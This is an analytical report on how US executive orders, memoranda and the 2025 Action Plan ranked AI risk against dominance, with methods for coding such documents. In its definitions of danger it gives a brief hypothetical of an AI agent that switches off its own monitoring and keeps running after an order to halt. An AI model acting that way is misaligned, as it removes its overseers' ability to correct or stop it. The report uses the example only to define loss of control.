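# How United States AI strategy documents ranked risk against dominance, 2019 to 2025

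## The documents and what they were for

Between February 2019 and December 2025, the administrations of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and then Trump again issued executive orders, memoranda and one action plan on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these documents touch on both the dangers of AI and the wish to stay ahead of other countries in it. Readers usually want to know whether American policy put safety or advantage first, and why that changed.

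In February 2019 Trump made it policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "leadership position" in AI, in the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Biden's main order on AI, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), began with the technology's potential for "promise and peril". In January 2025 Trump returned to the 2019 wording but replaced "leadership position" with "dominance", making it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in the text reprinted under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. These differences in wording are not enough to rank risk against dominance, because the documents differ in kind and in legal force, and presidents choose their words for reasons that may have little to do with what they fear or want most.

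### Four kinds of document

An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal departments. Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives a general definition of one. An order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), written for the Congressional Research Service. It binds officials and affects companies and citizens through how those officials apply the law, unless the president invokes a statute that reaches further, as Biden did in 2023 when he used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. Outsiders cannot sue simply to enforce an order's promises, and Trump's orders of February 2019 and January 2025 both end with a paragraph disclaiming any enforceable right.

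A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a notice about union membership that federal contractors had to give their workers. George H. W. Bush required it in 1992, and the next three presidents each reversed the policy after taking over from the other party: Bill Clinton in 1993, George W. Bush in 2001, and Barack Obama in 2009. Presidents have long revoked each other's orders on subjects unrelated to AI, so Trump's revocation of a Biden order on AI is, by itself, weak evidence about AI in particular.

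A national security memorandum serves a similar purpose for the defense and intelligence agencies. Biden signed National Security Memoranda (NSMs), and Trump signs National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPMs). The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* concluded that a presidential directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, and that both remain in force after the president who signed them leaves office, until a later president acts.

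Presidents classify many of their national security directives, and the texts may stay closed for years or decades after they leave office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Trump issued the first document in the series, the February 2019 order, on the same day as a memorandum on protecting the American advantage in AI. In the order, he called for an action plan under that memorandum and allowed officials to classify the plan in full or in part. Anyone who ranks the goals of 2019 from the published order may therefore be missing the part that dealt most directly with rivals.

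The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, issues memoranda signed by its director. These give agencies instructions for carrying out a statute or a management priority, according to the federal guide *OMB Memoranda*. OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), known as M-21-06, concerned how agencies should approach regulating AI outside government. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers agencies' own use of AI, except in national security systems. Russell Vought signed both, more than four years apart, which bears on whether American policy changed because new officials took over or because officials changed their minds.

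An OMB director can rescind a memorandum by issuing another, as Vought did when he replaced the Biden-era M-24-10 with M-25-21. Congress required a memorandum of this kind in the AI in Government Act of 2020, so a later administration can rewrite the rules for agency AI but would need a new law to eliminate them altogether.

In January 2025 Trump gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to submit an AI action plan, and he released it that July. Its recommendations take effect only when a president, an agency or Congress acts on them. The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed orders to speed permits for data centers and to promote exports of American AI, which gave parts of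 the second and third pillars legal force. A successor who dislikes the plan could ignore it without revoking it.

### From February 2019 to December 2025

The page counts below are from the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with two exceptions. The count for the 2019 order is from the official compilation of presidential papers, and the count for the Action Plan is from the plan's own layout.

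| Date | Document | President | Legal status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2019 | Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (7 pages) | Trump | No later document in this table revokes it |
| 17 November 2020 | OMB memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* | Trump | In use: OMB referred agencies to it in April 2025 |
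| 3 December 2020 | Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (5 pages) | Trump | In use: OMB listed it among current policies in April 2025 |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (36 pages) | Biden | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| 24 October 2024 | NSM-25, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (title shortened) | Biden | Trump rescinded and replaced it on 5 June 2026 |
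| 14 January 2025 | Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* | Biden | Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (about 600 words) | Trump | In force |
| 3 April 2025 | OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* | Trump | In force |
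| July 2025 | *America's AI Action Plan* (28 pages) | Trump | Never binding; still the administration's stated plan |
| 23 July 2025 | Executive Orders 14318 (data center permits), 14319 (ideological bias in AI that the government buys) and 14320 (AI exports) | Trump | In force |
| 24 November 2025 | Executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (AI for scientific discovery) | Trump | In force |
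| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (3 pages) | Trump | In force |

Biden's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, and three days later set out his own policy in about 600 words. Biden had left in place Trump's 2020 order on agencies' own use of AI, and in April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget still counted it among the policies behind its new rules. The office also referred agencies to M-21-06, a memo from Trump's first term, for advice on regulating AI outside government.

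EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* records the 2024 memorandum as the first national security memorandum on AI. The memorandum applied mainly to government rather than to companies, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Trump revoked the 2023 order but not the memorandum. Such directives survive a change of president, so it stayed legally in force for more than sixteen months of his second term. Treating it as void from January 2025 is therefore a legal error, although its legal status doesn't show how closely agencies followed it in those months.

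Trump ended Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026, in section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The official reasons, given in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), were that it was outdated, burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. These reasons come from the administration that replaced the memorandum, and neither document names the provision that caused the dependence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment by Vinh Nguyen and Michael C. Horowitz, says more modestly that Trump revoked "certain restrictions" from the Biden years. He kept a requirement that AI systems in national security work be reliable and controllable.

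### The goals and the risks

*Leadership* means being ahead of other countries in AI, for example by building the best models, even if others are close behind. *Dominance* means a lead that no other country can challenge, for example because every other country has to build on American chips and models for lack of anything comparable. Leadership was the usual word up to 2024, and dominance became stated policy in January 2025.

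"Leadership" remained in use after "dominance" was introduced, and the order that made dominance the policy has "leadership" in its title. By December 2025 Trump had used the two together, writing that leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains", in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both words often appear near *race language*, text that treats AI as a contest with a winner, whether or not it mentions China. Trump's order of November 2025, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, opens by describing America as "in a race for global technology dominance".

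On the side of danger, four terms need separating.

- *Misuse* is harm that people do on purpose with AI, as when a criminal group has a model write the code for an attack on a hospital network.
- *Loss of control* is an AI system acting against human intent in ways that people cannot stop or correct. An AI agent that switched off its own monitoring and carried on after an order to halt would be an example.
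- *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of mass harm, and it can come by either of those routes. A terrorist who used AI to design and release a new pathogen would have brought it about through misuse.
- *Rights and reliability harms* come from ordinary use, with no attacker and no runaway system: software that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, for instance, or that marks down job applicants of one race.

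Officials often combine these categories. The opening lines of Biden's 2023 order list fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation together, followed by lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Fraud is misuse and discrimination is a rights harm, but the reader has to sort them. The 2026 memorandum that replaced NSM-25 instead combines risks within a single requirement, "controllability", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That would cover both a system slipping out of human control and an ordinary malfunction.

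The distinctions matter because an administration can be strict about one danger and relaxed about another. Vought's memorandum of April 2025 begins with global AI dominance, but it also orders agencies to stop using AI in high-impact work if they cannot properly reduce the risks. The question of whether a document puts safety or advantage first therefore needs a separate answer for each danger.

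### A ranking on paper and a preference

A *stated ranking* is the order of importance that a document gives to its goals. A *preference* is what officials would give up, and for what, when two of those goals conflict. A stated ranking is useful but imperfect evidence of a preference.

Presidents seldom write executive orders or take a direct part in drafting them. In the usual process that Richards describes, an official drafts an order, OMB circulates it to the agencies with a stake in it, and they argue over the wording, commonly through at least three drafts. Justice Department lawyers then review the result. A sentence about civil liberties in an order about leadership may therefore reflect a strong conviction, or it may have been included to win one department's consent.

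The documents were also meant for readers outside the executive branch, including Congress, companies and rival countries. An order cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated, so a president has reason to describe AI in terms that will persuade legislators, whatever he thinks privately. Companies decide where to invest, and in the export order of July 2025 Trump asked industry groups to propose packages of American chips, models and applications for sale abroad. He gave strengthening relationships with allies as one purpose. A text meant to sell a product is unlikely to discuss its hazards frankly. In his 2019 order, Trump repeatedly warned about "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", and his promise to protect American technology from them was partly a signal to those countries.

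The Congressional Research Service observes that outgoing presidents use executive orders to secure a legacy, while incoming presidents use them to show quick action on campaign commitments. Biden signed his AI infrastructure order six days before leaving office, and Trump signed his order on dominance in his first week. Some orders may serve only to take a political position, according to Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins*.

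The statements of purpose had practical effects. In January 2025 Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order and to identify whatever conflicted with or obstructed the new policy, which was the single sentence about dominance. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. Officials therefore had to use dominance as the test for deciding which of Biden's safeguards to keep.

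## How to code a strategy document for risk and dominance

Coding a document means sorting its passages into categories under written rules, so that a second person applying them to the same text gets much the same result. The work has seven steps: choose comparable documents, obtain complete texts, divide them into units, write rules for each category, code the units, check how far the coders agree, and weigh the results. Some of the worst errors come in the first two steps.

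### Choosing comparable documents

Two documents are comparable if they have the same kind of author, the same legal force and the same subject. The Biden-era memorandum M-24-10 and its replacement, Vought's M-25-21, are comparable because both gave agencies rules for their own use of AI. Vought's M-21-06 of 2020 is less comparable to M-25-21 because it concerned AI outside government, and that change of subject may explain any difference in how they rank risk and dominance.

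The closest published precedent is *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), which applied 30 codes to 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organizations and news media. It examined when writers presented AI as a threat, with an identifiable enemy and a call for exceptional measures, and when they presented it as a risk that officials could manage through ordinary regulation. It treated the code "militarization" as a sign of the first approach and "regulation" as a sign of the second, and compared Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body set up to advise the president and Congress.

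| Code | Share of codings, Biden's 2023 order | Share of codings, Commission report |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

Each code is at least six times as common in one document as in the other. Much of that gap probably reflects what each document was meant to cover. A commission on national security will write about the military whatever its members think of AI's dangers, while Biden left most military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum that he signed a year later. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves explain the gap mainly by institutional mandate.

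The study also considers a second possible explanation, that threat language belonged mostly to Trump's first term and risk language to Biden's, but calls the evidence inconclusive. For example, Trump's 2020 order on federal use of AI reads more like the risk group. The government texts cited end in 2024, so the study cannot show what happened when dominance became the stated policy.

Anyone who quotes these figures should say which Commission report they describe. The article's reference list gives the interim report of November 2019, published under Trump. The Commission's final report, published in March 2021 under Biden, is a different and far longer text. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count 696 references to China in the report they coded. That number is surprisingly high for an interim report and more plausible for the final one, which runs to more than 700 pages, so a recount is needed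 before anyone relies on it.

### Getting the whole text

The obvious place to collect the documents is AGORA, an archive built by researchers at Georgetown University and Purdue University. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes a collection of laws, regulations and similar texts that deal directly with AI, each tagged from a list of 77 codes for risks, harms, policy tools, incentives and fields of use. AGORA is a good research tool, but someone using it to compare risk with dominance can go wrong in at least three ways.

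The archive aims to hold every executive order on AI since 2020, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. Trump's order of February 2019, the first in the series, predates that range, so a coder has to get it elsewhere.

AGORA's archived copy of the July 2025 Action Plan poses a worse problem because it leaves out the pages where the race language is concentrated. The official version, titled *Winning the Race*, opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (White House, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The introduction then begins by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in *Noteworthy*, 2025, an annotated excerpt from the Washington think tank CNAS). AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* omits both passages and starts at the first pillar, where the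 stated aims are to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and to "maintain global leadership in AI". A coder who worked from that copy could easily file the plan under leadership.

The omission fits the archive's purpose. AGORA's annotators consider only operative text, meaning text with practical effect, and the Emerging Technology Observatory gives explanatory preambles as an example of what doesn't count. It also warns that the archive's copies are unofficial and may differ from the originals. Leaving out a preamble matters little to a lawyer asking what agencies must do, but it removes a good part of the evidence a researcher would use to measure dominance.

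The archive's labels need checking too. AGORA lists the Action Plan as "enacted", which the archive defines as approved and finalized by officials. The plan was never binding, so a researcher who filters for enacted documents will get recommendations as well as laws.

Coders can't read the classified annex to Biden's 2024 memorandum or the 2019 plan that Trump let officials classify. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that secret national security documents may be missing from its data too. Officials are more likely to classify a plan for countering a rival than a rule about biased hiring software, so public texts probably understate rivalry. They may also understate the most serious dangers, such as an assessment of how AI could help someone build a weapon. A coder can't correct for either problem but can record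 which version of each document they used and which parts are known to be missing.

### Dividing the text and writing the rules

A unit is the piece of text that receives a code. AGORA's staff divide documents into segments that often follow the documents' own sections. These segments are fine for finding material, but one section of a long order may contain ten instructions to six departments. Sentences are better for measuring how much space a goal takes up, although some, like the opening list of dangers in Biden's 2023 order, need more than one code.

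Commands need their own unit, which is one action by one official or agency. The Action Plan presents its recommendations as bullet points, and a bullet can contain more than one. In one bullet, the Action Plan recommends reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, and also reviewing its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions. This is one recommendation if the coder counts bullets, but two if the coder counts actions. Either method is defensible, as long as the coder chooses it before starting and uses it for every document.

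Category rules should specify what each category includes and where it ends. The rules below follow the earlier definitions of leadership, dominance and the different dangers.

| Category | Code a unit here when it | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | sets being ahead of other countries as an aim | Having the most powerful systems in the world is leadership, since others may be close behind |
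| Dominance | sets an unchallenged lead as the aim | The word "dominance" alone is enough, because officials chose it over "leadership" |
| Race language | treats AI as a contest with a winner | Counts whether or not the text names a country |
| Misuse | concerns people using AI to do harm | Theft of a model counts only if the text points to harm that could follow |
| Loss of control | concerns AI acting against human intent in ways people cannot stop or correct | An ordinary malfunction goes under reliability |
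| Rights and reliability harms | concerns discrimination, privacy breaches or errors in ordinary use | Political slant in a chatbot's answers gets a separate code |
| Unspecified security | mentions security without a clear danger or rival | Move it if the neighboring sentences settle the meaning |

Catastrophic risk works best as a second tag that a coder adds, to mark scale, to a unit already coded as misuse or loss of control. A scam and an engineered pandemic are both misuse, so a single total for misuse doesn't show how many units concern catastrophic risk, which is what most readers want to know.

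The last row is there because "security" is the hardest word in these documents to code. It can mean protecting an AI system from hackers, protecting people from harm that AI causes, or protecting the country from a rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied their code "security" 1,367 times, more often than any other code in their results. It overlapped with "risk" 145 times, with "threat" 90 times and with "adversary" 25 times. A coder therefore can't tell from a high count for "security" whether an author feared the technology or China.

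*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policies on "safety & security" and "national security" as separate goals. Several of the 24 experts interviewed for it said the two overlap in practice, and some wanted the overlap reduced. The researchers kept it and allowed a policy to score on both. That seems right, because many provisions serve both goals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a rule that AI companies must guard the weights of their best models (the numbers that make up a trained system) so that China cannot copy them. The motive is rivalry, but the rule also keeps those models away from criminals and terrorists.

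A coder should be free to give a unit two codes, and to code what a provision does separately from the reason given for it. For example, the Action Plan recommends research into how AI models work internally and how to control them, on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The action is safety research, but the stated purpose is largely military use. If the rules allowed only one code, two sensible coders could disagree indefinitely about which to choose.

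Keyword searches do badly on all of this. A search for "China" misses Trump's 2019 reference to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" and the Action Plan's complaint that "our adversaries" have raced ahead in collecting scientific data. A search for "bias" returns both discrimination by race or sex, which concerned Biden, and the "ideological bias" that Trump's officials wanted out of government software.

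Even a search for the word "evaluation" can mislead a coder. The Action Plan calls on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. That passage belongs under rivalry, but a search would list it next to tests of whether models can help with bioweapons.

### Coding and checking agreement

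Coders should first try the rules on documents outside the comparison and rewrite any that are confusing. They should then code the compared documents separately. Removing names and dates helps, because a coder who knows that a sentence is Trump's may read it as more aggressive than the same sentence under Biden's name. Even then, coders can often tell from the style which president a document came from.

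The simplest check on the result is the percentage of units on which two coders agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes the part that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the agreement observed and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder had handed out codes at random, at his or her own usual rate. Suppose two people read 200 passages and decide whether each one concerns risk. Each answers yes 100 times. They agree on 85 yeses and 85 noes and split on the other 30 passages, so observed agreement is 170 out of 200, or 85%. By chance both would say yes a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say no a quarter of the time, which makes chance agreement 50%. Then:

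κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The coders' kappa was 0.70, meaning they achieved 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Coders can agree on nearly every passage and still have a low kappa when a category is rare, as loss of control is in most of these documents. If each coder finds it in only 10 of the 200 passages, and they agree on 5 of those, they also agree that it is absent from 185, so observed agreement is 95%. But because both say no almost every time, chance agreement is already 90.5%, and kappa falls to about 0.47. The low score is fair because the coders agreed on only a third of the 15 passages that at least one of them picked out. A claim about how much a president wrote on loss of control would therefore be poorly supported.

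Arnold and colleagues faced the same imbalance, since most of their 77 codes do not apply to most documents. They used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and penalizes rare categories much less than kappa does. On the invented figures above, AC1 would be 0.94, while kappa is 0.47. Two separate pairs of people coded the same 21 documents. AC1 averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.43 to 1 across individual codes. The range is more useful than the average here, because a researcher who cares about one code needs the figure for that code. For a rare code, it is best to publish the raw counts as well.

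Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no test of agreement between coders. Their sixfold gaps would probably remain even if the coding were somewhat inconsistent, but reporting results to two decimal places implies a precision that nobody has shown. Even high agreement would not prove the coding correct, because two coders can share the same misunderstanding.

### A language model as the coder

Coding documents by hand is slow. AGORA had 168 fully coded documents when it opened in July 2024. In October 2025, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that a language model had classified more than 950 of the archive's documents. According to CSET, the team chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after testing five models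 against six human reviewers on six documents. A test on six documents is weak evidence that a classifier will be reliable on hundreds, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, says that a systematic validation is still under way.

The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A score of 2 means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. A score of 3 means it sets out explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. Hung and colleagues then counted the scores for the 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The middle column below shows percentages of all documents, calculated from their counts.

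| Kind of risk | Documents that mention it, of 684 | Of those, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 (43%) |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 (33%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 (26%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 (43%) |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 (22%) |
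| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 251 (37%) | 41 (16%) |

The category "Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" roughly matches catastrophic misuse. "AI pursuing its own goals" is the closest match for loss of control. It appears about a third as often, and only ten documents in six years discussed it in detail. "Dangerous capabilities" covers both, because it includes skills such as weapons design and deception whether the harm comes from a malicious person or the AI system itself. Adding it to the other two would count some passages twice.

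The ordering is believable, but the exact numbers are less reliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to count a risk as covered merely because a document uses governance language. The initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that an early version of the project set aside its finding on "governance failure", the danger that oversight will not keep up with the technology, because the model did not interpret the category well enough. Hung and colleagues do report a figure for that category, but they don't count a document just for describing a governance structure.

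If governance language inflates the scores, it would inflate Biden's more than Trump's. Biden's 36-page order is full of reporting duties, standards and review boards, while Trump's order of January 2025 has almost none.

A related confusion may have inflated the count for unsafe competition. Under the project's definition, a document should count only if it treats racing as a danger, because developers in a hurry may release unsafe systems. Officials often mention competition, but usually as something to win. It would be odd if more than a third of federal AI documents warned against the race, so a person should read a sample of the 251 before quoting the number.

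The appendix also mistakenly puts the definitions of fraud and weapons under each other's headings. This is probably a slip in the table. If the counts were swapped too, the figures for cyberattacks and weapons would be 160 mentions and 62 detailed treatments.

Even with perfect scores, the mapping could not rank risk against dominance, because it covers risk but has no category for leadership or dominance as goals. It also gives proposed bills the same weight as signed orders, so a bill section on research fellowships in river forecasting counts as much as Biden's order. The totals combine what Congress, the agencies and two presidents wrote, and don't show any one administration's view. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes the scores for each document, so someone comparing a dozen strategy documents could code the texts by hand and then use those scores as a second opinion.

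### Four measures of weight

Once the units have codes, the remaining question is how much each goal counts for. Four measures are practical, and they often disagree.

The easiest measure is share of text, the percentage of sentences or words that carry a given code. Percentages are necessary because the documents differ so much in length. A single mention of risk takes up far more of a 600-word order than of a 36-page one. The denominator also matters. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells divide by the total number of codings in a document, which depends on the codebook. If 20 of a document's 80 codings concern risk, the share is 25%. Adding a code for innovation that applies 40 times lowers the share to about 17%, even though the document has not changed. Dividing by the number of sentences avoids this.

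The deeper weakness of counting text is that some goals need more words than others. An official who requires safety tests has to define which models need testing, who runs the tests, what they must report and by when, but an official can declare dominance the aim in one sentence. Trump's order of January 2025 did so, and a coder who relied on share of text would give that sentence almost no weight, although officials had to judge Biden's safeguards by it.

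A coder notes which goals appear in the title, opening lines, policy statement and main headings, and in what order. This can reveal priorities that a word count misses. Hurried readers see only those parts, and officials who must interpret an unclear instruction will look to the policy statement. But openings are also written for rhetorical effect. A coder who relied on placement alone would classify Vought's April 2025 memorandum under dominance, despite its strict rules for high-impact AI.

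Operative provisions, the passages in which a president or agency orders or recommends a specific action, are harder to fake than rhetoric. A coder counts how many serve risk reduction and how many serve dominance. The count is more informative if the coder also ranks provisions by strength, with duties that have a deadline and a named official first, duties without them second, and recommendations or encouragement last. Nearly everything in the Action Plan is a recommendation, so its totals are only partly comparable with those of an order.

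A list of provisions still gives each one equal weight, so it understates the strongest ones. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report to the government did more than a dozen requests for studies could. A list also overstates orders that officials never carry out. Experts told Carvão and colleagues that a policy's wording gives an incomplete picture without its funding and enforcement, and one suggested including a line for enforcement in every scoring rubric. Coding the text can't supply that information, so coders have to check the provisions against what agencies later did.

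The most direct evidence of a ranking is a clause that sets which goal an official must put first when two conflict. Vought's instruction to stop high-impact uses whose risks agencies cannot properly reduce puts safety ahead of adoption. The Action Plan has several clauses that do the reverse. It recommends limiting some federal AI funding for states whose AI rules may make that funding less effective, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It also recommends reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's past cases for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Both passages put innovation ahead of public protection when the protection restricts innovation too much.

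The limit depends on the word "unduly", which the plan does not define. An official who likes regulation and one who dislikes it could each apply the clause in good faith and reach opposite results. Such clauses are also rare, since agencies can agree on a draft most easily by praising both goals and leaving the conflict for later. Some phrases look like rankings but are boilerplate, such as "consistent with applicable law", which appears in executive orders on every subject and is not evidence of how a document ranks AI goals. A coder should exclude these phrases first, then quote each remaining clause in full, because there are so few that a total would be less informative than their wording.

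Combining the four measures into one score would require deciding how much weight to give each. Carvão and colleagues do something similar within each of their policy goals. In their rubric for safety and security, testing and evaluation counts for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%. They acknowledge that such weights are value judgments, and they cite work on climate policy in which small changes in weights led to large changes in conclusions. The experts they asked about the numbers found them too abstract to criticize.

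Combining the measures into one score can make the ranking depend on the weights. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 3, one document scores 3 for the space it gives to risk and 1 for its commands on risk, while a second document scores 1 and 3. With equal weights, they tie at 2. The first ranks higher, by 2.2 to 1.8, if space counts for 60%, and the second ranks higher by the same margin if commands count for 60%. The texts provide no basis for choosing between those weights, so a careful analyst reports the four measures separately and, if readers insist on a single ranking, shows whether it holds when the weights change.

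## The 2019 and 2020 documents: leadership and public trust

Trump launched the American AI Initiative on 11 February 2019 with *Executive Order 13859*. He wrote that the United States was already the world leader in AI research and deployment, and he made it policy to keep and extend that lead. He gave two main reasons. Leadership would protect the country's economy and security, and it would let Americans shape how AI developed elsewhere, in line with their own values.

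Five principles guide the initiative:

- achieve technological breakthroughs, for the sake of science, competitiveness and national security
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI
- train workers to develop and apply AI
- foster public trust in AI, and protect civil liberties, privacy and American values in its use
- promote an international environment that supports American research and opens markets to American companies, while keeping critical technology away from rivals

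The fourth principle comes closest to a statement about risk. In it, Trump presented trust and civil liberties as necessary "in order to fully realize the potential" of the technology.

The order turns most of this into six objectives for agencies: fund research, open up government data, reduce barriers to the use of AI, improve standards, train people, and carry out a plan to protect the American advantage. The objective on standards mentions "attacks from malicious actors", but this refers to attacks on AI systems, not attacks that use AI.

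Many of the order's commands were weak. It required agencies that fund AI research to treat it as a priority and budget an "appropriate" amount, but did not specify a sum. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding* quoted Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, complaining that there was not "a single cent in new funding". The order defined AI as the full extent of federal investments in it.

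### Section 8 and the unnamed rivals

Section 8 is only three short paragraphs of a seven-page order, but it contains some of the firmest commands. Trump gave his national security adviser 120 days to organize an action plan for protecting the American advantage in AI against "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Once Trump approved the plan, every agency that had received the companion memorandum had to follow it in all its AI work, including work under the order itself. The plan might therefore require an agency to close a dataset it had just opened to outside researchers.

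The order did not name China or any other country. The danger it associated with rivals was "acquisition", which could cover both buying an American company and stealing its code. It did not describe what a rival might do to Americans with AI. It also did not mention a race or winning one, so under the coding rules it counts as leadership without race language.

Journalists still linked Trump's 2019 executive order on AI to China. Bloomberg Government called it a clear response to Beijing, and O'Brien (2019), in *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*, pointed out that it came after China and other countries had pledged large investments. The analyst Gregory Allen also connected it to growing competition with China, in the South China Morning Post's *Is Trump's AI executive order a Sputnik moment for the US?*. A remark by one of Trump's own officials is better evidence than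 these outside interpretations. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, talked about "winning the race for AI" when he discussed the initiative, according to the magazine Entrepreneur. The magazine also noted that the official messaging did not name China.

A year later Kratsios, by then the government's chief technology officer, and his deputy Lynne Parker introduced the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's progress report, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). They wrote that "a time of global power competition" made leadership more urgent than ever, and in the next sentence promised to develop AI in ways that promote public trust and respect privacy. The report describes the United States leading "together with like-minded allies", which is much milder than dominance.

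People in the administration were thus talking about an AI race in 2019, but Trump kept that language out of the order. A researcher who coded speeches and interviews as well as orders would find more competitive language in the first term than one who coded only the orders.

### M-21-06: what caution would cost

In section 6 of the 2019 order, Trump gave OMB 180 days to issue guidance to agencies on regulating private AI, and told it to publish a draft first to help ensure public trust. Vought published the draft in January 2020 and signed the final version, M-21-06, that November, about fifteen months late.

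The Office of Management and Budget required an agency that wanted to regulate AI to identify a problem and ask whether existing rules, state law or private action already dealt with it. The agency also had to assess how a new rule would affect "AI innovation and growth", and compare the risks of an AI system with those of whatever the system would replace. If the AI reduced the overall risk, regulators should presumably allow it. For example, a self-driving truck that sometimes kills people could be acceptable if it kills fewer than human drivers do.

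Vought came close to ranking the goals outright when he wrote that agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard, denies society its benefits and could undermine America's position as global leader. This wording is as open to interpretation as "unduly" in the 2025 Action Plan, because hardly any regulator would admit that its standard was impossible to meet. Vought did allow stricter treatment of riskier systems, for which agencies were to consider the effect on individuals, the need for backups, and how people would detect and repair failures.

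The warning about losing the lead was not in the January draft. Comparing the two versions from the Office of Management and Budget gives an unusually direct view of what officials changed:

| Subject | January 2020 draft | November 2020 final |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to avoid excessive caution | Society would lose the benefits of AI | Society would lose the benefits, and America could lose its lead |
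| Risks listed under public trust | Privacy, individual rights, autonomy, civil liberties | Much the same, plus public health, safety and security |
| Value of regulation to industry | Sound approaches promote trustworthy AI, and so public trust | Also, rules that reduce accidents can build trust and help AI industries grow |
| National security | No instruction to weigh it under "safety and security" | Agencies should consider it where relevant |
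| "Strong" or "general" AI | Explicitly outside the memorandum | Sentence deleted, though the focus is still on "narrow" AI |

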